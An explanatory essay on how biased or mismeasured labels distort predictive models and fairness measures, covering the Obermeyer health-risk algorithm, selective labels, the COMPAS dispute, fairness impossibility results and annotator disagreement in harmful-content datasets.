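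The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the software's predictions with how ill the patients were.

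At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Yet the software worked as designed. Its makers had trained it to predict spending, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

Spending depends on access to care as well as illness. Black patients in the study had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. They went to the emergency department more often and had fewer outpatient appointments. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

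Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect in two ways that people often confuse. One was a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but no developer could get that result just by training on a new label, because the simulation used knowledge of who was ill.

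They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Switching the label from total cost to chronic illnesses nearly doubled their share.

The patients chosen by the illness model accounted for modestly less of all spending than those chosen by the cost model (12.1% against 16.5%) but more of all chronic illnesses (14.8% against 10.5%). The software's maker then confirmed the original problem in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

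Spending suits an insurer deciding how much money to set aside, because the insurer needs to predict spending, including the effects of unequal access to care. A hospital wants to know who will benefit from extra care, and illness is an imperfect label for that. Obermeyer and colleagues say that hospitals assume the neediest patients will benefit most, but some very sick patients may gain little from a coordinating nurse, while a less sick person who keeps missing appointments may gain a great deal. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this gap between good predictions and good decisions as a recurring flaw of predictive systems, alongside the mismatch between target and construct. To measure benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally after assigning some places at random.

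### Records made by earlier decisions

The hospital had spending figures for everyone, but many institutions see an outcome only for the people they selected. Researchers call this problem selective labels. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

The resulting errors can go in either direction. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 low-income applicants. She lends to 20 of them because she knows from talking to them that their families will help, but she doesn't record this. Eighteen repay. Of the 80 she turns away, 48 would have repaid. In the bank's records, low-income borrowers repay 90% of the time, but only 66% of the whole group would have repaid. If the bank trains a model on these records and lends to all similar low-income applicants, about a third of the loans will fail.

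In other cases, the missing outcomes keep a prejudice from being tested. If an employer never hires people without degrees, a model trained on its records has no evidence that such people can do the job. In his lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), Barocas notes that people an organisation avoids get no chance to show that they are exceptions to the pattern.

More data of the same kind will not help. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, accepting some losses to learn whether they would repay. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers who study bail compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some people the strict judges would detain. The comparison works only if the judges see similar cases.

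Earlier decisions can also distort recorded outcomes. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained to predict those decisions will learn to reject these graduates too. Training it instead on the job performance of the people hired removes that error but brings back the problem of selective labels.

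In policing, crime records can also affect which crimes are recorded later. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, and the police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If each patrol records five offences, the police will record 300 in the first district and 200 in the second. A department that assigns next year's patrols in proportion to these records will again send 60 and 40, so the records will never show that the districts have the same amount of crime. If the department instead moves ten patrols each year to whichever district has more recorded crime, the gap in the records will grow while offending stays the same.

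Real records show signs of this. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did the same. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets than their drivers' speeds could explain. The problem is probably smaller for crimes like burglary, which the police mostly hear about from victims, although people who distrust the police may not call them.

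### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a predictor to a model can do harm when the label is biased, even if the predictor is accurately recorded and improves predictions of the label. Developers usually assume that an extra predictor is harmless, because the model will use it if it carries useful information and ignore it if not.

Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. One lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other where only a tenth do. The first person probably committed about four offences and the second about twenty. If the average is ten offences in both places, and a person's number of offences tends to move halfway towards the average from one year to the next, the first person will commit about seven offences this year and the second about fifteen. But the first can expect about 3.5 arrests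 and the second only 1.5.

A model that knows the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but a judge who reads the score as a prediction of crime will rank the two people the wrong way round. A model that knows only their past arrests will give them the same score, which is also wrong as a prediction of crime, but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the predictors already in the model and Z the extra one. Leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y if, among people with the same X,

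Cov(Z, Y′) and Cov(Z, Y) have opposite signs.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The result holds when the fuller model's prediction changes linearly with Z, as in many standard models. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice is right and more information generally helps.

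Developers can calculate the covariance with the label, but usually not the covariance with the true outcome. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, the researchers compared a model based on age and past arrests with one that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had no record of who actually reoffended, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Adding location made the predictions of crime worse under some assumptions, but better when living in a heavily policed area was assumed to be strongly enough linked to offending. The study therefore gives a good reason to doubt a predictor like location, but doesn't establish whether a particular court should drop it.

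The same thing can happen in medicine. Patients who live close to a hospital tend to use more care for any given illness. Among patients who cost the same last year, those who live closer may therefore be healthier but cost more next year. Adding distance to a model of spending could make the model better at predicting bills and worse at finding sick people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also worked with data from Obermeyer's study, which are unusually valuable because they record both spending and health.

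### Choosing between imperfect labels

Every label is imperfect, and an institution that waited for a perfect one would never decide anything. Human decision-makers also use bad proxies, such as the reputation of an applicant's university, and seldom write them down. So pointing out that a model's label is not the outcome we care about is a weak criticism on its own.

Some labels are worse than others, and people can often find out which. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, unlike errors that fall mainly on one group. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that spending was a poor measure of health without having a perfect one. They compared the patients selected using spending with those selected using a second measure that was closer to what the hospital wanted.

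The second measure, a count of chronic illnesses, also has faults. It treats arthritis and heart failure alike, and it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may miss more of their illnesses, and the true gap would then be larger than the study found. The researchers therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, and found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients than among other patients with the same risk score. A conclusion is much safer when it rests on agreement between measures with different weaknesses than on agreement between several arrest-based scores, which share the same weaknesses.

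Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep their algorithms private, so researchers seldom get the predictions, inputs and later outcomes together. The companies and their customers could often make the comparisons with little effort, by training the same model on two or three labels and checking who enters or leaves the selected group.

American employment law gives employers a reason to try other target variables. If a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer can defend it as necessary to the business, but the people suing can reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Passi and Barocas point out that a different target variable might serve the employer equally well with less effect on the group. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low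 priority, but it did not change the statute.

Comparison works less well when people disagree about the goal. In the invented shop, hiring Ella and Femi instead of Ana and Ben would raise the average rating from 3.75 to 4.6 and lower yearly sales by £130,000. The owner can learn the size of this trade-off from the data, but not whether the higher ratings are worth the lost sales.

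## Fairness measures and their dependence on the label

The usual way to check whether an employer's model treats groups fairly is to compare its decisions across groups. Researchers have proposed many such comparisons, and most use the labels to determine who deserved selection. Mistakes in the labels therefore affect both the model trained on them and the test of its fairness.

### The main measures

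In the formulas below, D = 1 means a system selects a person, for example for a loan. Y = 1 means the label marks the person as qualified, for example because they repaid the loan. A and B are two groups, and P(D = 1 | A) is the probability that the system selects a member of group A.

Demographic parity requires the system to select the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Under demographic parity, if a bank lends to 30% of the applicants in one group, it has to lend to 30% in the other, regardless of who would repay. The formula does not include the label Y, which in this example is repayment.

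Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two measures that do use the label. Equal opportunity requires the system to select the same share of the qualified people in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

This share is the true positive rate. The remaining qualified people, whom the system wrongly rejects, make up the false negative rate (FNR). Equalised odds adds that the system must also wrongly select the same share of unqualified people in each group, which is the false positive rate (FPR):

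P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Calibration applies to a score, S, instead of a decision. Among people with the same score, the same proportion must have the outcome in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

The equivalent for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity. It requires the share of selected people who are qualified, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group.

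Demographic parity is the only one of these measures that doesn't use the label. Hardt and colleagues thought that using the label was an advantage. A model that predicts the label perfectly always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, so developers can make a system fairer by making it more accurate. The same model violates demographic parity whenever the groups have different base rates (shares of people with Y = 1). They wrote that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches what actually happened, which is a good argument if Y does record what happened.

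### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns the COMPAS reoffending score. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Their report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treated any score above "low" as a warning of risk. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

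Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to be arrested again. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the score. In their analysis, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants with low scores were arrested again, compared with 56% and 53% of those with medium scores and 75% and 73% of those with high scores. They objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, and that it had studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed the scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended.

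The two sides were answering different questions. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely COMPAS is to flag him anyway. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the answers are connected. If base rates differ, a score whose flags are sometimes wrong, but equally reliable for both races, cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each. In any group with base rate p,

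FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system correctly selects pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct selection, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people it wrongly selects, and dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

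Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly selects 400 people and wrongly selects 100, or 20% of the 500 people without the outcome. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, it correctly selects 320 and wrongly selects 80, or 13.3% of the 600 without the outcome. A person without the outcome is therefore one and a half times as likely to be wrongly selected in the group with the higher base rate.

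In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova's formula implies that if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would still have flagged 38% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23% of the white ones. Different base rates therefore account for most of the gap that ProPublica found. Chouldechova still found substantial differences in error rates at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. She also calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would make COMPAS miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%.

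Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score cannot be calibrated in both groups and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) surveys these results and notes that every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible. For example, a system that selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups has equal error rates, but it will select 50% of a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 44% of a group with a base rate of 0.4.

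These theorems rule out perfect agreement between the measures, which leaves open how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered this for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They added up a score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups, giving more weight to violations where both groups are well represented. The total always equals

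mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

The bracketed term measures how much more common members of group A are among people with the outcome than among people without it. A more accurate score therefore reduces the total violation across the fairness measures. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. These methods also tended to increase the total, because they made predictions less accurate.

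There are also ways around the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that calibrates the scores and then separately equalises the error rates of the decisions. Its own approach allows for people changing their behaviour in response to the decision rule, so base rates are no longer fixed.

### When the records are wrong

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in each group are qualified for a job. The employer's records are correct for everyone in group A, but in group B they wrongly list 100 of the qualified people as unqualified. A model learns to reproduce the records exactly, which it could do if those 100 people had something in common, such as a degree from a college that the employer had always ignored.

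| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are really qualified | 500 | 500 |
| People the records mark as qualified | 500 | 400 |
| People the model selects | 500 | 400 |
| True positive rate, by the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, by the records | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value, by the records | 100% | 100% |
| Real true positive rate | 100% | 80% |

This model rejects a fifth of the qualified people in group B and none in group A, yet it satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds, calibration and predictive parity. Its total unfairness by Elzayn and Goldin's formula is zero, because it makes no errors when judged by the labels. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness that comes from mismeasured labels.

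The model does violate demographic parity, since it selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. An employer might still not notice anything wrong. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and 40% is exactly four-fifths of 50%.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formula for the hidden error when labels are selective and the institution has to fill in outcomes for the people it rejected. If the labels are right for everyone selected, then

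true positive rate by the labels = real true positive rate × κ

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the number of people who are really qualified divided by the number whom the labels mark as qualified. In group A, κ is 1. In group B it is 500/400, or 1.25, which turns a real rate of 80% into an apparent 100%. If κ differs between groups, equalising the apparent rates will not equalise the real ones. Unfortunately, an employer can calculate κ only by finding out how many people are really qualified, which is the information its records lack.

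The recorded base rates here are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the earlier calculation, where they forced the false positive rates to differ. But the real base rates are equal, so the fairness measures conflict only when they are computed from the records. A developer should therefore check where the base rates came from before attributing a gap in error rates to the impossibility theorems.

Something similar could have happened in Broward County, because arrests miss many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared, or solved, 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 64% of defendants of each race reoffended, and that the police caught 80% of the Black reoffenders and 61% of the white ones. Then 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants would have new arrests, which matches the records. But if the police caught 80% of reoffenders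 of both races, the same arrest rates would mean that 64% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants had reoffended. These catch rates are invented, but the arrest records fit both cases equally well.

Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in arrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", not bias in the score. Arrests do reflect both kinds of behaviour. But a court that wants to know who will commit crimes needs to separate defendants' behaviour from police behaviour, which testing COMPAS against arrests cannot do.

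### Two assumptions about records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why people can look at the same records and disagree about what is fair. They start from the gap between a construct, such as a college applicant's potential, and its proxy, such as exam results. They define fairness as giving similar decisions to people with similar underlying qualities. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so applying the definition requires assumptions about them.

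One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that records preserve the real differences between people, apart from small errors. A college can then be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. The other assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of underlying qualities. A large gap between their records must then come from how those qualities were measured, so the college should give the groups similar results overall.

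A policy that is right under one assumption can do harm if the other is true. In the job example, an employer who trusts the records selects 400 people from group B, which is right if only 400 are qualified. If 500 are qualified, 100 qualified people are rejected. An employer who assumes that the groups are alike selects 500 from each. If only 400 people in group B are qualified, that employer hires 100 unqualified people, who may displace better candidates from group A if jobs are scarce.

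Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that "we're all equal" can be a moral position as well as a factual claim. A college might accept that exam results accurately show who is better prepared, but refuse to penalize applicants for having attended bad schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the factual and moral versions as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but the two differ in practice. Evidence that the groups really differ would refute only the factual version. A student whom an exam underrated may need no help after admission, while one from a bad school may need extra teaching.

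Both assumptions may also be false. Group B might contain 450 qualified people, in which case the groups differ, but by less than the records show. Friedler and colleagues allow for this case, but it leaves an employer with no simple rule to follow, because the employer would need to know how much of the recorded gap is real.

We cannot get that answer from the records, because they show 500 and 400 whether the real number in group B is 400, 450 or 500. Collecting more records in the same way would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Hardt and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of everyone's label, group and score may not reveal what the score is based on. They constructed two imaginary cases. In one, the score uses group membership, or something closely tied to it such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which determines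 who repays and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object to the first score but not the second. Yet labels, groups and scores have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test based only on those three can distinguish them.

The employer could check the records against outside evidence by offering a work trial to 100 randomly chosen people whom the records mark as unqualified in each group. If group B has 500 qualified people, about 17 of its 100 should do well, and none from group A should. If the records are right, nobody from either group should. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly checked health spending against chronic illness. The trial works only if people agree on what counts as doing well and it treats both groups fairly.

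### Penalties and benefits

How much each kind of error matters depends on what happens to the people a system selects. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing rule that gives defendants with high scores the longest permitted sentence, t_max, and everyone else the shortest, t_min. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between Black and white defendants' sentences is then

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

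Suppose a flag adds 12 months in jail. At the error rates ProPublica found, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest. Good calibration would not prevent this gap. When a flag leads to a penalty, the most serious error is usually flagging someone wrongly, so the false positive rate deserves particular attention.

Courts can also use risk scores to offer help. Chouldechova gives the example of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal score intended partly to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. If a county used COMPAS to allocate places on a drug treatment programme, the same error rates would disadvantage white defendants, because COMPAS rated 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who were. When selection brings a benefit, passing over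 people who need help is usually the more serious error, and equal opportunity compares the rate of this error across groups.

Other errors mostly harm people other than the person misjudged, but an institution still has to weigh that harm. A court that releases a dangerous person puts the public at risk, and a treatment programme that admits people who do not need it has fewer places for those who do.

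Under-recording can hurt or help a group, depending on the decision. When people labelled "qualified" get jobs, the 100 qualified people missing from group B's records miss out on jobs. If Y = 1 instead means that someone committed a punishable offence, 100 offenders in group B escape punishment, and group A receives more punishment for the same behaviour. Over-recording has the opposite effect. An auditor should therefore look for missing positives when the label leads to a benefit, and for excess positives when it leads to a penalty.

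### For and against demographic parity

Demographic parity compares selection rates without using the label, so a biased label cannot hide a difference in them. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) argues that a model can count as fair under label-based measures even if it perfectly reproduces past discrimination, whereas demographic parity keeps the old base rates from passing straight into new decisions. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, consider demographic parity most relevant where reliable labels are hard to get and being selected is desirable, as in hiring and credit. They prefer equal opportunity in areas such as healthcare, where diagnoses are reasonably accurate and missing one is especially harmful.

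*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) provides some support from experiments with artificial data whose labels mismeasured the real outcome. The only effective remedies were adjusting the model's decisions to meet demographic parity and leaving group membership out of the model.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. One is that it equalises selection rates without ensuring that the people selected are qualified. In the job example, the employer could achieve parity by selecting another 100 people from group B. If it picked them at random from the 600 whom the records mark as unqualified, it would find only about 17 of the 100 qualified people it had missed. The true positive rate would rise from 80% to 83%, and the employer would also hire about 83 unqualified people. The policy works much better if the model ranks the qualified people it missed above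 the others it rejected, perhaps because their work experience resembles that of people with good records.

An employer can also reach parity by selecting only 400 people from group A. That rejects 100 qualified people without helping anyone in group B.

The other objection is that parity can rule out accurate decisions when the groups really differ. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a screening programme that invited equal shares of both would waste many of its appointments on men. People who get loans they cannot repay may end up worse off than if the bank had rejected them. Chouldechova considers parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, but well suited to hiring and college admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

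Demographic parity also leaves some of the label's influence in place. Its formula does not include labels, but developers normally train the model on them, so they still affect whom the model selects within each group. If a shop wants good service but trains its hiring model on sales, parity will require the model to select the same share of applicants from each group, but in every group it will favor people who are good at selling.

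For these reasons, demographic parity often seems more useful as a warning sign than as a target. An employer that finds a difference in selection rates has good reason to investigate its records, but it cannot tell from the difference alone whether the records or the groups account for it.

### Learning from bad labels

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when labels are biased, requiring equal opportunity can make a model more accurate, although people usually expect fairness requirements to reduce accuracy. With this requirement, training on only the biased data can find the rule that would be most accurate on correct data.

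In this example, each group again has 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified. The best possible rule is right about 90% of the time and selects 500 people from each group, 450 qualified and 50 unqualified. Group A's records are correct, but group B's records wrongly mark a random 60% of the qualified people as unqualified. Group B's records therefore mark only 180 of the 500 people the rule selects as qualified, and 20 of the 500 it rejects.

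By these records, the best rule makes 340 errors in group B and rejecting everyone makes only 200, so ordinary training would produce a model that rejects the whole group. But random errors affect the same proportion of the qualified people whom the best rule selects as of those whom it rejects. The best rule therefore still satisfies equal opportunity by the records, selecting 180 of group B's 200 qualified people and 450 of group A's 500, or 90% of each. To satisfy equal opportunity, a model that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject every qualified person in group A, and it would make the fewest recorded errors by rejecting everyone in that group. This would raise the recorded errors across both groups from 440 to 700, so training that requires equal opportunity would produce the best rule instead.

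For errors of this kind, Blum and Stangl showed that the method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and ν is the share of group B's qualified people whom the records mislabel. In the example the left side is 0.26. If group B makes up no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the condition holds for any ν below 1. Group A then supplies enough reliable data to outweigh group B's bad labels. A more general version of the theorem also covers data from which some members of group B are missing.

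The result depends on strong assumptions. Group A's records must be sound, the groups must have equal real base rates, and the best rule must be equally accurate in both. In effect, the proof assumes that "we're all equal". It also assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models, but still requires the most accurate model to be fair and robust.

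Equalised odds would not have worked in the example. According to the records, the best rule selects 10% of the unqualified people in group A and 40% of those in group B, because so many qualified people in group B are wrongly recorded as unqualified. Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate. They are clearly right when qualified members of group B are missing from the data, since the best rule then selects a smaller share of those who remain. Their judgement seems too strong for this example, where nobody is missing, because the best rule selects 500 people from each group and makes fewer recorded errors than any other rule that satisfies parity.

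The most important assumption is that the mislabelling is random. In the earlier example, the model could predict which members of group B would be mislabelled in the records, because they had all gone to the same college. The model already satisfied equal opportunity according to the records, so requiring it would have changed nothing. Real prejudices probably often work this way, since an employer who looks down on a college will tend to look down on all its graduates.

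Label bias can make a fairness measure move in the wrong direction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments with models that outline parts of images. The researchers scored the models by how well their outlines overlapped the labelled ones. They corrupted labels in a set of celebrity photographs and kept the clean labels for comparison. As they increased the corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the real gap, measured against the clean labels, rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who saw only the corrupted labels would have thought that the model was becoming fairer.

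Ceccon and colleagues compared label bias with having too few people from a group in the training data. They introduced one problem or the other into seven datasets, trained models on them and tested the models on unaltered data. One dataset uses American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the original data, the true positive rate was 0.08 higher for men than for women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data increased the gap only to 0.09. Relabelling 80% of the high-earning women as low earners instead increased it to 0.52. On chest X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.03 with the same kind of removal and to 0.40 with the same kind of relabelling.

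The effect was much weaker in the COMPAS data, where no amount of relabelling changed the gap significantly. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can infer a person's group from the other data. Census details such as marital status almost reveal a person's sex, so the model could learn to underrate only women. Race was harder to infer from the COMPAS data, so the bad labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups.

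They also found that when 20% of a group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding a group. The datasets were also mostly tables in which a model trained on one group worked reasonably well for the other, which may not be true of face or voice data. The "undamaged" test data were the original records, so for COMPAS the researchers still treated arrests as the true outcome.

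Another approach is to state how the labels went wrong and have the model correct for it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this with a programming language for probabilistic rules. A developer can write, for instance, that the records mislabel a certain share of qualified people in one group, and the model then estimates what the labels would have been without that bias. In tests on unbiased data, the model's accuracy came close to that of a model trained without the bias. But the researchers had introduced the bias themselves and knew its form, while an employer would have to find out how its own records went wrong before writing the rule.

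## Who labels harmful content, and what they are asked

An employer rarely learns how its records went wrong. Problems with harmful-content labels are easier to trace because the labels are people's opinions of a text, so researchers can show the same text to other people or ask a different question about it.

Suppose 100 annotators read a comment. Eighty belong to a group in which 10% find it harmful, and 20 belong to a group in which 70% do. Eight from the larger group and 14 from the smaller one flag the comment, 22 in all, so a majority vote labels it "not harmful". The label would change only if the smaller group made up more than two-thirds of the annotators.

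Most datasets use far fewer annotators per comment, so the label also depends on who happens to read it. If five of these 100 people read the comment, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them belongs to the smaller group, and a majority of the five will flag it only about 7% of the time. Five people from the smaller group would flag it about 87% of the time. Storing the share of votes instead of the majority preserves the 22% figure but not who flagged the comment, so a comment that bothers 22% of every group would get the same label.

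The arithmetic doesn't show that the majority is wrong. If the comment insults the smaller group, its members probably know best how much it hurts. But if it contains a swear word that 14 traditionally minded readers dislike, many people would side with the other 78.

### Whose opinions the labels record

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the smaller collection, tweets rated more likely to be in this dialect were labeled "offensive" more often (a correlation of 0.42).

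Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, a model trained on that collection marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94% against 88%). This was possible only because annotators had called the great majority of the tweets in African American English offensive, and the model usually gave those tweets the same label.

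Some of the correlation may come from how the tweets were chosen. The smaller collection began with a search for words on an online list of hate speech terms, and Black Americans use some slurs among themselves in a friendly way. An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives better evidence about the annotators. They showed 1,351 tweets to three groups of online workers. Workers given no extra information answered that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% for those who were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the instructions changed the labels. The new labels may not all have been more accurate, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

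Annotators' attitudes can matter more than their race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans about their beliefs and had them rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, found the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who believed that hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53). Black annotators rated the posts only slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

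Annotators with high scores for racist beliefs were also more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary labelling. Its links between attitudes and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction, but fewer were statistically significant. A dataset maker who recruits the right mix of races could therefore still end up with an unusual mix of attitudes.

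For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions, and a single "yes" made that person's overall rating of the conversation "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, 33% of the remaining ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

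Racial groups in DICES differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino annotators agreed most by a standard reliability score, and white annotators agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence views of safety more than others. The gap between the annotators and the in-house specialists who write Google's rating guidelines was larger. In 30% of the conversations, a specialist said "unsafe" and most annotators said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

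Real outsiders often flag more harm than insiders do, unlike those in the invented example. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders flagged more posts as harmful overall, especially posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, though, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw.

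Two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree sometimes, so group membership does not explain all of the 27.5%. Also, a language model wrote the posts, and real users might write differently. Existing moderation tools matched the insiders' labels 63.6% of the time on average. That is a poor result, because about 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that never flagged anything would have scored about 60%.

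### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and some try to reproduce a range of opinions by telling a model whom to imitate. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), for example, describes a separate model judge for each of 30 demographic combinations, such as Asian women of Generation X.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether such instructions work. They asked 23 models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the spread of answers from human annotators in different groups. Without instructions about identity, the models' answers were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators.

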